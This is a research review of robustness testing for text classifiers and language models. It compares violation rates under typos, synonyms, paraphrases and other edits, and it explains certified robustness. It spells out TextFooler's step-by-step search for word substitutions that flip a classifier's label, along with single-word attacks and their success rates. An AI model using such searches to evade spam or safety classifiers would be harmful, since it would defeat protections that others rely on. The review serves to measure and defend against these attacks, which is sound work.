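The 25 per cent for sentiment counts changes in score, whether or not the label flips. In the description of their testing tool, Cho and colleagues call the task "continuous sentiment analysis" and allow the score to move by 0.1. An edit that raises a favourable review's score from 0.70 to 0.85 is therefore a violation, although any sensible cut-off would label both versions "positive". The same edit would pass the earlier test by Ribeiro and colleagues, who counted only label changes and used 0.1 as the threshold for ignoring those that came with a small change in probability. The share of sentiment labels that flipped in Cho and colleagues' study could be far below 25 per cent, but it can't be calculated from the published rates.

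The 17 per cent for inference does count changes of label, but it mixes different kinds of relation. Four are logical relations that apply only to inference. Under one of them, if a text implies two others, the model must not call those two contradictory. This rules out one of the three labels, and the models almost never violated it. The four relations together produced violation rates of 0 to 2 per cent on some 12,000 tests. Without them, the rate for inference is about 18 per cent.

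The overall rate also combines invariance relations, which require the output to stay the same, with directional ones, which require it to change. The invariance relations and the few logical ones together make up 87 per cent of the tests. Based on the published rates for each relation, their violation rate is about 16 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for the directional relations. Among the directional relations, the rate was 27 per cent both for replacing words with antonyms and for adding a negation, and 39 per cent for removing keywords.

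A high violation rate for directional relations can come from flawed relations as well as model errors. In the flute example, the right label is still "neutral" if the premise becomes "A man is not playing the flute", since he could be playing something else at a concert. A relation that requires a different label would count this correct answer as a violation.

Neither end of the published range of 0 to 80 per cent describes an ordinary edit. The zeros come from the logical relations just mentioned. The 80 per cent comes from relation extraction, where exchanging two people or things with an unequal relation, such as parent and child, should produce the opposite relation. The rates for common edits that should change nothing lie much closer together:

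| Edit | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Capital letters changed | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | 11% |
| Spaces added | 12% |
| Active changed to passive, or the reverse | 15% |
| Translated into another language and back | 16% |
| Paraphrased | 17% |
| Characters swapped | 18% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 19% |
| Word misspelled | 20% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |
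| Characters replaced at random | 23% |

The first row is a baseline for the others. Cho and colleagues included a relation, taken from research on fake news, in which the follow-up input is identical to the source input. The models still violated it in 10 per cent of about 11,200 tests. Changing the capital letters caused no more violations than changing nothing, and extra spaces caused only slightly more. Paraphrases, synonyms and typos raised the violation rate by between 7 and 13 percentage points.

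Subtracting the full 10 points probably understates how often edits cause violations, though. Only about half of the tests without an edit come from question answering and inference, compared with more than three quarters in most of the other rows. The other two tasks have higher violation rates in general, so the noise in those rows is probably somewhat below 10 per cent. It should also be lower for inference than for tasks with free-text answers, because a model can reword its reply to an inference question without changing the label.

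All three models are more than two years old. The version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023, and the other two from 2024. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three and had the lowest rate, which suggests that newer models would do better, but three models are not enough to establish a trend.

### A small encoder on film reviews

Karanam and Bhargav found far lower rates with a much older and smaller model. Their DistilBERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, changed 1.5 per cent of labels after a typo, 3.5 per cent after a change of word order and none after synonym replacement. The 3.5 per cent represents seven of about 200 reviews, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per cent.

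DistilBERT's task was easier than the one Ribeiro and colleagues gave their models. The reviews that Karanam and Bhargav print are about films, like the sentences DistilBERT was trained on, whereas BERT was trained on film reviews and tested on airline tweets. Most of the edits also seem to have been mild. In the table of sample violations, each typo drops one letter from one word ("exceed" becomes "exced"), and each change of word order swaps the first two words. Elsewhere Karanam and Bhargav give slightly stronger examples, such as a sentence with two misspelled words and one with a phrase moved to the front.

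The researchers' choice of synonyms may explain much of why no labels flipped. The software replaced only words on a list they had written in advance, for example changing "good" to "great". That change makes a favourable review more favourable, so it is unlikely to turn a "positive" label into "negative". A review with no listed words stays unchanged, so its label can't flip. If only 50 of the 200 reviews contained a listed word, finding no flips would still be compatible with a true flip rate of almost 6 per cent.

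Synonyms have caused more problems when software or a language model chose them. Cho and colleagues had Hermes 2 write the synonyms and found violations in 19 per cent of tests, although some of those were correct responses to a stronger word, such as "superb" for "great". *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) used a standard software library to alter student answers that a language model then graded. Synonyms hurt the grading more than typos, scanning errors or random extra words did, while paraphrases made almost no difference. The study examined two wrongly graded answers, and in both the supposed synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. A list written by hand avoids such mistakes but leaves out the less obvious synonyms that writers use. A good synonym probably has a small effect on a fine-tuned encoder, but 200 reviews and a short list aren't enough to show that the effect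 is zero.

Only 28.5 per cent of labels changed when Karanam and Bhargav added a "not", but this is weak evidence about how DistilBERT handles negation in sentences that people would write. Their software inserted the word by template, and one result was "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". It is unclear whether this sentence is favourable, unfavourable or meaningless, so a classifier that keeps its label has not clearly failed. The study also lists this sentence as a violation, although its label changed from negative to positive, as the relation requires.

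### The effect of the task

Comparing studies can't show how much the task affects how often labels flip, because the studies also use different models and edits. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used the same edits on three tasks. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, the larger BART, and two versions of a small Qwen model, one with an output layer for the labels and one that writes the label as text. For each task they set aside 2,000 texts and discarded those the classifier got wrong. They mainly studied edits to influential words, but they also deleted one word at random for comparison. The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped after a random deletion.

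| Classifier | Sentiment of film reviews | Topic of news articles | Type of software issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| BART-large | 12.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen with an output layer | 14.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen that writes the label | 10.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

For every classifier, the rate on film reviews was at least three times the rate on either other task. Sentences in SST-2 average about 19 words, and a single word often carries the sentiment. Deleting a word like "superb" can remove the reason for the label, so the classifier may be right to change it. A news article about football mentions the sport in many places, so its topic stays clear when any one word is deleted. An automatic check for meaning and fluency removed about nine tenths of DistilBERT's flips on film reviews, so most of the 12 per cent may not be failures.

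*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found an even wider gap between tasks for a single model. The study put typos into a fifth of the characters in 450 texts, 150 from each of three datasets. One small typed decision model changed its label on 28 per cent of the texts from HANS, a set of inference problems in which premise and hypothesis deliberately use almost the same words. On descriptions of patients for medical triage, it changed at most 3 per cent. The study attributes this lower rate to redundancy, since a description contains several signs of urgency and enough of them survive the typos. The rate over all three datasets was 16 per cent, which implies about 17 to 20 per cent on the third, another set of inference problems.

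The task can also keep flip rates low when the edit is large. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) had eight language models approve or deny requests according to stated rules, and tested the effect of adding narrative details meant to stir emotion but irrelevant to the rules. These additions change far more of the text than a typo does, but only 194 of 6,734 decisions (2.9 per cent) flipped, even with some randomness in the replies. Of these, 106 went from "approve" to "deny" and 88 went the other way, so the share of approvals hardly changed. The models included GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as older, weaker ones such as Mistral 7B, so the low rate can't be due only to newer models. A clear rule probably helps, because it leaves few borderline cases.

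How much the task matters also depends on the model. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) applied edits specific to public health to three datasets of health questions. Under one type of edit, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 5 to 11 per cent of questions, depending on the dataset, and Mistral 7B on 15 to 38 per cent. Testing Mistral only on the dataset where it flipped least would therefore have underestimated its highest flip rate by more than half.

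The same experiment again shows that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal how many answers flipped. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both flipped on about 19.5 per cent of questions, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. The study concludes that Qwen more often switched between two wrong answers. That may be right, but the accuracy figures would be the same if Qwen had instead changed more wrong answers to right ones.

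### The strength of the edit

Studies use the word "typo" for edits of very different strength. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one character with its neighbour. Cho and colleagues report that their software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which many readers would not recognise. Heavy typos affect a fifth of the characters, or about 20 in a text of 100 characters. The violation rates are 4 to 10 per cent for one swapped character in a tweet, 20 per cent for the misspellings, and 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the model, for the heavy typos. The rates don't rise steadily with the number of errors, because the tasks and models also differ.

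Within a single study, stronger edits reduce performance more. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of open models on five tasks in several languages, with typos at levels of 10, 40 and 70 per cent. Average performance fell steadily as the level rose. On inference, one of the more robust tasks, the accuracy of the Qwen models was almost unchanged at 10 per cent, and even the weakest family lost fewer than 10 points at 70 per cent. These are changes in accuracy, however, and the flip rates could be much larger.

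Formatting edits usually flip the fewest labels. In the study of typed decision models, removing all capitals and punctuation flipped only 0.9 per cent of labels for one of the models. Cho and colleagues likewise found that changing capital letters made no difference beyond noise. Still, it is hard to predict which surface edits are harmless. Adding a random web address or user name flipped 24.8 per cent of labels for Amazon.

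Two studies that describe an edit in the same words may have made different edits. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber* that each research group writes its own code for typos or synonyms, and that small differences between the programs make the resulting rates hard to compare. Tran offers a public library of 68 precisely defined edits. All except those that need a language model return the same text whenever they run with the same settings. Until researchers adopt a shared set of edits like this, a difference of a few points between two studies means little.

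### The way of comparing outputs

How a label is read from a language model can also change how often it flips. The study of typed decision models tested Qwen3.5 4B, an ordinary language model, on texts with heavy typos. The typos flipped 10.7 per cent of labels when the software read the label from the probabilities of a single word, and 14.9 per cent when the model wrote its reply in a structured format. The model and texts were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 4 points comes from how the label was obtained.

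Chen and Besenk found a much larger difference between two Qwen classifiers, one with an output layer and one that writes its label. When a separate language model rewrote news articles to remove or weaken a randomly chosen word, 2.9 per cent of labels changed for the first classifier and 18.3 per cent for the second. When a random word was simply deleted, the two rates were nearly equal. Something about the rewritten articles must have affected the second classifier. Unusual formatting is a plausible cause, since Chen and Besenk report that models which write their answers are sensitive to it.

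When answers are free text, the method of comparing them can be at fault. Terragni notes that the similarity score becomes part of the oracle. By default, the software of Cho and colleagues treats two answers as equivalent if they score 0.8 or above and as different if they score 0.4 or below. A pair that scores 0.6 would apparently violate a relation that requires equivalent answers and also one that requires different answers. This may explain part of the 32 per cent for relation extraction, where two differently worded answers can both be right. Classifiers with fixed labels don't have this problem, so that figure shouldn't count as evidence about text classifiers.

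Other studies measure whether the model labels the edited text correctly, rather than whether the edit changed the label. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the sentiment of 50 texts. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84 to 88 per cent of tests, depending on the edit, and Gemini passed 74 to 90 per cent. GPT-4o did worst on three kinds of edit, including synonyms and typos, with 8 errors in 50 on each. This 16 per cent error rate is not a violation rate, because the two models had labelled only 86 to 94 per cent of the original texts correctly, and many of the errors probably existed before the edits. With 50 texts, the confidence interval around 16 per cent is also wide, from about 8 to 29 per cent.

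The same caution applies to larger studies that measure accuracy. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that meaning-preserving edits lowered performance on widely used benchmarks by up to about 21 per cent. In Tran's experiments on multiple-choice science questions, replacing words with ones people easily confuse left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

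### The rates side by side

The table lists the main violation rates in per cent. A dash means that the table has no comparable figure, and a range covers different models, tasks or versions of the edit.

| Edit | Ribeiro and colleagues: tweets, five classifiers | Cho and colleagues: four tasks, three language models | Karanam and Bhargav: film reviews, DistilBERT | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
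| None | – | 10 | – | – |
| Typos | 4–10 | 18–23 | 1.5 | 6–16 in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* |
| Synonyms or neutral words | 9–16 | 19 | 0 | – |
| Word order | – | – | 3.5 | – |
| Paraphrase | – | 17 | – | – |
| Capitals, spaces or punctuation | – | 10–12 | – | 0.9 in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* |
| Irrelevant additions | 7–25 | 11 | – | 2.9 in *The Paradox of Robustness* |
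| Names of people or places | 2–21 | – | – | – |
| One random word deleted | – | – | – | 1–15 in the tests of Chen and Besenk |
| Edits that imitate evasion | – | – | – | 0–91 in the tests of Wang and colleagues |
| Negation added, output should change | – | 27 | 71.5 | – |

The column for Cho and colleagues has the highest rates for typos and synonyms, but those rates include noise between repeated runs, sentiment scores that moved without crossing a boundary, and free-text answers. The DistilBERT test used mild edits on familiar material, and that model normally gives identical answers to identical texts. The gap between 19 per cent and zero for synonyms therefore doesn't show that a small encoder is more stable than a large language model. Testing that would require giving both models the same edited texts and comparing only their labels.

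## How much higher is the rate when edits are chosen to cause a failure?

Most of the rates in the previous section come from testers who edited texts by a fixed rule, without checking how the classifier responded. Someone who keeps trying edits until the label flips will succeed far more often. TextFooler, the best-known method of this kind, flipped BERT's label on 80 to 96 per cent of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. This rate depends heavily on which edits are allowed, and it fell to between 5 and 15 per cent when other researchers allowed only very close synonyms.

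### Average and worst case

Let E(x) be the set of allowed edits of a text x, for example every version in which a listed synonym replaces one word. The flip rate of that single text is

r(x) = (number of x′ in E(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / (number of x′ in E(x))

Over N texts, the two rates are

average rate = (1/N) Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

worst-case rate = (number of texts with r(xᵢ) > 0) / N

The average rate is the probability that a random allowed edit to a random text flips the label. The worst-case rate is the share of texts that have at least one allowed edit that flips the label.

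Suppose a sentence has five replaceable words with four synonyms each, which makes 20 one-word edits. If only one of them flips the label, the sentence has a flip rate of 5 per cent, but it counts as a failure in the worst case, where the edit is chosen to flip the label. With a hundred such sentences, the average rate is 5 per cent and the worst-case rate is 100 per cent. If instead five of the hundred sentences flip on every edit and the rest never flip, both rates are 5 per cent. The worst-case rate can't be lower than the average, but how much higher it is can't be calculated from the average alone.

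Both rates also depend on which edits are allowed. If the tester may replace several words at once, the same sentence has 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 edited versions. If the label flips whenever the harmful synonym is present, and only then, it flips for 625 of these versions, or 20 per cent. Enlarging the set of allowed edits can raise or lower the average rate, but it cannot lower the worst-case rate.

F_any, the share of texts that flip under at least one of k edits, lies between the two. If a tester draws k different edits at random, the chance of finding the one harmful edit among the 20 is k/20, which is 5 per cent with one edit and 50 per cent with ten. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose another compromise, tested on images, that requires a classifier to withstand most edits instead of all of them. For text, this would mean counting a failure only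 if r(x) exceeds some tolerance. The example sentence would pass with a tolerance of 10 per cent and fail with one of 1 per cent.

### TextFooler

A long text has far too many edited versions to try them all, so researchers use search methods that try the promising ones first. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's labels and scores. It works as follows:

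1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the right label falls. Rank the words by this fall and drop very common ones such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up as many as 50 words with similar meanings. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text. Discard it if a separate model, which scores how similar two sentences are, gives the new text too low a score.
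4. Run the classifier on the remaining versions. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original text and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the score of the right label the most, and go on to the next word.

If the list of words runs out before the label flips, the search has failed for that text.

Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 texts from each dataset. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.0 to 6.6 per cent by replacing about 14 per cent of the words. On long film reviews, it reduced the accuracy of an older, simpler network from 89.2 per cent to zero by replacing 3.5 per cent of the words.

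They also ran a version that chose the words to replace at random, but changed the same share of words and searched for synonyms in the same way. The table gives the results for BERT in per cent. The last two rows are attack success rates, calculated from the other rows as a share of the texts that BERT originally classified correctly.

| | Film review sentences | News topics | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
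| Accuracy before edits | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Accuracy after edits, random words | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy after edits, influential words | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Success rate, random words | 21 | 14 | 34 |
| Success rate, influential words | 87 | 87 | 96 |

Choosing the words by influence made the search three to six times as successful. Even the rates for random words are higher than randomly chosen edits would give on average, because the program changed about a fifth of each text and picked the synonyms that did the most harm.

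Targeting influential words without searching for an edit that works has a much smaller effect. Chen and Besenk compared deleting a random word with deleting the most influential word in each text. For DistilBERT, targeting the influential word raised the share of edits that flipped the label from 12.1 to 17.6 per cent on film reviews, and from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent on news. When a language model removed or weakened the word and an automatic check discarded bad edits, an average of 4.6 per cent of edits to influential words flipped the label across all classifiers and tasks, compared with 3.9 per cent for random words. These rates are per edit, so they aren't comparable with TextFooler's. Still, they suggest that most of TextFooler's success comes from trying further edits when one fails.

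### What later evaluations found

The 2019 success rates are now mainly of historical interest because many of the replacements were poor synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". They then tightened the similarity thresholds until people agreed on average, and added a grammar checker. The success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent on five datasets.

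They also showed that the search method affects the success rate much less than the rules for allowed edits do. On film reviews, a far slower search that combines and mutates many candidate texts raised the rate from 91.1 to 95.0 per cent under the loose rules, and from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent under the strict ones. With either search, the rate was more than 80 percentage points lower under the strict rules.

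The strict figures may underestimate the worst case. Under the strict rules, TextFooler ran the classifier only about 27 times per sentence. Ranking the words of a 20-word sentence presumably takes most of those runs, which leaves few for trying synonyms. A threshold high enough to exclude nearly all bad synonyms probably excludes some good ones too. However, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached an even more favourable conclusion about BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, finding that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning.

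### Changing a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks had changed only one word. This was true of 17 per cent of TextFooler's successes against BERT on news topics and 49 per cent on film reviews. They therefore measured how much damage each word in a classifier's vocabulary can do. For a word w, they define

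κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts that flip when w replaces one of their words, at any position

and for the classifier as a whole

ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over all words in the vocabulary)

ρ is the share of text-word pairs for which putting the word in any position of the text leaves the label unchanged. Computing it exactly means trying each of about 30,000 words in every position of every text. For BERT, this took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews. ρ was 90.9 per cent for news and 83.8 per cent for film reviews.

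These values imply that an average news text has some 2,700 words in the vocabulary that can flip its label, even though BERT withstands about 91 per cent of text and word pairs. When Xu and colleagues searched for a harmful replacement among only the 50 most damaging words, they flipped 82.7 per cent of the news texts and 93.5 per cent of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. They counted an edit only if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.8.

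The measure ρ is an average over words but a worst case over positions, since a pair counts as a failure if the word flips the label in even one position. The flip rate for a random word in a random position must therefore be lower than 1 − ρ. The average also includes words that reverse the meaning, so replacing "good" with "terrible" in a film review lowers ρ even though the label should flip.

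Xu and colleagues needed to change only one word to flip 80 to 90 per cent of texts, while Morris and colleagues found success rates of 5 to 15 per cent with several, probably because Xu and colleagues allowed any word, not just synonyms. For example, inserting "online" often made BERT label business news as technology news. The extra word adds something to the text but needn't change its topic, and annotators judged that 87 per cent of the edits to news texts and 93 per cent of those to film reviews preserved the right label. However, they rated the similarity of the edited news texts at only 3.47 out of five, below the four that Morris and colleagues required. BERT seems fairly stable when a close synonym replaces a word, but much less so when an irrelevant word does.

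### Recent results

Failure rates are still high in worst-case tests of newer classifiers. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied searches that use only the predicted label and run the classifier at most 100 times per text. Their targets included two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one comparison, a search succeeded on 12.9 to 51.5 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. They found that language models were highly vulnerable when only prompted and more robust after fine-tuning.

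Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, tested small classifiers based on Mamba, a type of network that reads a text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. These classifiers labelled 85 to 88.5 per cent of all texts correctly before any edits, but only 50.5 to 53.5 per cent after a search over synonyms. The search therefore succeeded on about 40 per cent of the texts that were labelled correctly at first. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set rather than by the texts labelled correctly at first, which would lower TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 87 to 74.5 per cent.

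Random typos can also cause large drops in accuracy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on recognising what a user wants from a short request, and random typos lowered their accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 points. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost 11.7 points, so high accuracy on clean text did not guarantee stability. The study used only one random set of typos, and the exact losses might differ with another.

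All of these classifiers are small by the standards of 2026. Searching for failures in a large commercial model is expensive because each attempt is a paid request. TextFooler needed an average of 166 requests for a film review sentence and about 4,400 for a long news article. Random changes in a model's output can also be mistaken for the effect of an edit. If a prompted model gives a different label in 1 per cent of repeated runs on the same text, and these changes are independent, a search with 100 requests has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one flip that no edit caused.

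### Proofs that no edit works

A search that finds no harmful edit doesn't prove that none exists. Certified robustness is a proof that every allowed edit keeps the right label. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, write the condition for a text x with right label y as

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in E(x)

The robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of texts that satisfy this condition. It is usually impossible to compute directly, but a proof and a search bound it from opposite sides:

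certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy after a search

Some texts satisfy the condition although the proof method can't show it, and others violate it although the search finds no harmful edit.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) obtained such proofs with interval bound propagation. They allowed up to eight synonyms for each word, in any combination, so the median film review had 10³¹ possible versions. The method covers all of them in a single calculation.

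It starts from the fact that a network represents each word as a list of numbers, its word vector. For each position in the text, the program finds the smallest and largest value that any allowed word has in each coordinate:

lⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ

where φ(w) is the vector of word w, and the minimum and maximum run over the original word and its synonyms. These intervals form a box that contains all the allowed word vectors.

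The program then calculates what range of values each layer of the network can produce from the ranges of the layer before. If a layer computes a weighted sum Σ aⱼxⱼ + b, the result must lie between m − s and m + s, where

m = Σ aⱼ(lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b and s = Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ)/2

For a function that only increases, the program only needs to apply the function to both ends of the interval. Jia and colleagues derived similar rules for multiplication and for the function that turns scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the program has an interval for each label's score. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no allowed edit can flip the prediction.

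This proof can fail even when none of the allowed words changes the label. Suppose a classifier reads one word and labels it positive if 2x₁ − 3x₂ is above zero. The allowed words are "good" with vector (1.0, 0.2), "nice" with (0.8, 0.5) and "fine" with (0.6, 0.1). Their scores are 1.4, 0.1 and 0.9, so the label is always positive. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The formulas give m = 0.7 and s = 1.0, so the score lies between −0.3 and 1.7. The proof fails because this interval includes negative values, although the score of −0.3 occurs at the corner (0.6, 0.5), which isn't the vector of any of the allowed words.

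This slack grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep the intervals narrow. The table gives their results on long film reviews, in per cent, for a convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time.

| | Normal training | Training with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before edits | 89 | 81 |
| Accuracy after a search | 7.9 | 75.0 |
| Certified accuracy | 0.1 | 74.2 |

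For the specially trained network, the robust accuracy on the 1,000 reviews tested must lie between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent. The bounds were too far apart to be much use for a third network, trained on extra copies of the reviews with random synonyms. It scored 35.2 per cent after the search and 0.3 per cent with the proof, and its robust accuracy could be anywhere in between. Where the proof does work, it certifies the 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

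### How far certification reaches

Interval bounds have not been extended to large language models. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they gave no usable result even for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar were still working with networks of about two layers, although their certificates can cover texts of any length. Bouri and colleagues certified 90.7 per cent of texts in a dataset of Yahoo questions by limiting how steeply and how unevenly the output can change, but they derived their method only for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads word by word.

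Language models split words into pieces, which is another obstacle. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) states that interval methods don't apply to models that work on characters or parts of words. That is too strong for characters, since *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) verified a character-based classifier against character substitutions. Models that work on parts of words are harder to verify, presumably because a synonym may have a different number of pieces from the original, which shifts everything after it.

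Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the labels that a model returns. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to language models. The software makes many random variants of a text by replacing some of its words, classifies each variant, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(T(x)) = c

where T(x) is a random variant of x. Changing one word of x changes the mix of variants only to a limited extent, so a label with a large enough lead must stay ahead. In this way, an average over random edits yields a guarantee about the worst case. The guarantee applies to the vote g and not to the underlying model f, and every decision requires many runs of the model. Because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

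A certificate covers only the edits on its list. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, point out that a certificate for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller". They also took networks trained with interval bounds and tested them on template sentences containing a simple negation. The networks labelled between 39 and 50 per cent of the sentences correctly, no better than guessing between two labels.

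### When each rate is appropriate

When wording varies by accident, the average rate is the relevant one. A patient who describes chest pain to a triage service writes one message, without knowing which wordings the classifier handles badly. If 19 of 20 equally common natural wordings get the right label, the chance of a wrong label is 5 per cent. Reporting the worst case would make almost any classifier look useless for this purpose.

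The worst-case rate is appropriate when the writer wants a particular label. A spammer needs only one version that gets through the filter, and can usually try again after a failure. Limiting attempts helps, since someone who tries three of the 20 edits at random finds the harmful one only 15 per cent of the time. But a writer who learns from each reply does better than chance, and successful edits can spread. Xu and colleagues found that the most damaging 0.1 per cent of words could each flip at least 39 per cent of news texts and 49 per cent of film reviews, so people can reuse such a word without searching for one themselves.

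Some classifiers receive text from both kinds of writer. Most patients who write to a triage service just describe their symptoms, but some will reword the message until it gets them an earlier appointment. The operator needs to know the average flip rate for the first group and, for the second, the share of texts whose output flips within the number of attempts the service allows.

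## How many reported violations are real failures?

A reported violation is a real failure only if the classifier labelled at least one of the two texts wrongly. In a 2022 check, people read a sample of reported failures and judged 56 per cent to be real. In a 2025 check, the share was 62 per cent. Both shares are averages over very different edits. In the 2025 check, between 0 and 70 per cent of violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task.

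### Two causes of false alarms

False reports more often come from edits that change which label is correct. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, describe a film review that praises "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". A testing program replaced "powerful" with "terrible". A classifier that then changes its label from positive to negative is correct, but the test reports a failure.

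The other cause is a faulty comparison of outputs. When Cho and colleagues asked language models for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, "son" and "successor" were both acceptable answers. If the similarity score between two such answers is too low, their software counts a violation.

Cho and colleagues found no such errors in the inference task, which has fixed labels. They can still occur when a language model writes its label in a longer reply and software has to extract it. *LGMT* (2026), which studies logical reasoning with the answers "True", "False" and "Unknown", therefore treats a violation as a sign of faulty reasoning only after excluding translation and extraction errors.

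The same study tries to prevent faulty edits by changing logical formulas rather than English sentences. Each change follows a rule that provably preserves the formula's truth, and a language model then translates the result into English. For example, one edit adds "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion "TikTok has chat features or video features". Since the addition is false, the new conclusion is true exactly when the old one is. The translation can still go wrong, and most reviews or descriptions of symptoms would be hard to write as formulas.

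### Same meaning or same label

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, and occasionally the reverse happens. The table gives an example of each. The top-right example comes from Morris and colleagues, and the two in the bottom row come from Huang and colleagues.

| | Right label stays the same | Right label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning stays the same | "film" becomes "movie" in a review labelled for sentiment | "why" becomes "wherefore" in a text labelled as modern or early modern English |
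| Meaning changes | "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" becomes "at cinema", labelled for sentiment | The same edit in an inference problem with the hypothesis "I went out for the movie" |

In the last case, the right label changes from "contradiction" to "entailment".

An invariance relation on labels requires the label to stay the same, even if the score changes. Replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a sentiment score, but it should not change the label "positive". If the labels are one to five stars, though, the label may rightly change too.

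One edit can justify opposite changes in two scores. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage.

Checking directly whether an edit changed the correct label requires someone to label the edited text, which is the work metamorphic testing is meant to avoid. Automatic checks mostly measure similarity of meaning instead. They reject some edits that preserved the correct label and accept some that changed it.

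### Edits made by searching for a failure

Huang and colleagues tested five publicly available BERT classifiers: two for sentiment, two for inference and one for detecting equivalent questions. They applied four editing programs to 400 texts from each dataset, which produced 8,000 edited texts. The classifiers appeared to fail on 3,262 of these, or 41 per cent.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 apparent failures from each dataset. Three native speakers with university degrees labelled each edited text and rated how natural it was and how well it kept the original meaning. In 44 per cent of cases, most readers chose a different label from that of the original text, so the researchers counted the case as a false alarm. The edit failed to preserve the meaning in 71 per cent of cases and produced unnatural text in 57 per cent. Only 15 per cent had neither problem.

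At least 27 per cent of the sample (71 minus 44) had a changed meaning but an unchanged label, so a tester who discarded every edit that altered the meaning would also discard many real failures.

If the 44 per cent false-alarm rate holds for all 3,262 apparent failures, about 1,435 were false alarms and 1,827 were real. The real failures would then make up 23 per cent of the edited texts. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real failures, but this seems to be a mistake.

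The 44 per cent may be somewhat too high. Inference has three labels, so even when an edit changes the correct label, the classifier may switch to the third one and still be wrong. The readers also seem to have labelled only the edited texts, so an error in the dataset's original label would look like an effect of the edit. In 66 of the 500 cases, readers judged the meaning unchanged but chose a different label, and Huang and colleagues had two experienced annotators re-examine these.

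Three of the four editing programs search for words that make the classifier fail, as TextFooler does. This kind of search tends to pick bad synonyms, because a change such as replacing "powerful" with "terrible" is very likely to flip the label. The 44 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for typos or ordinary paraphrases.

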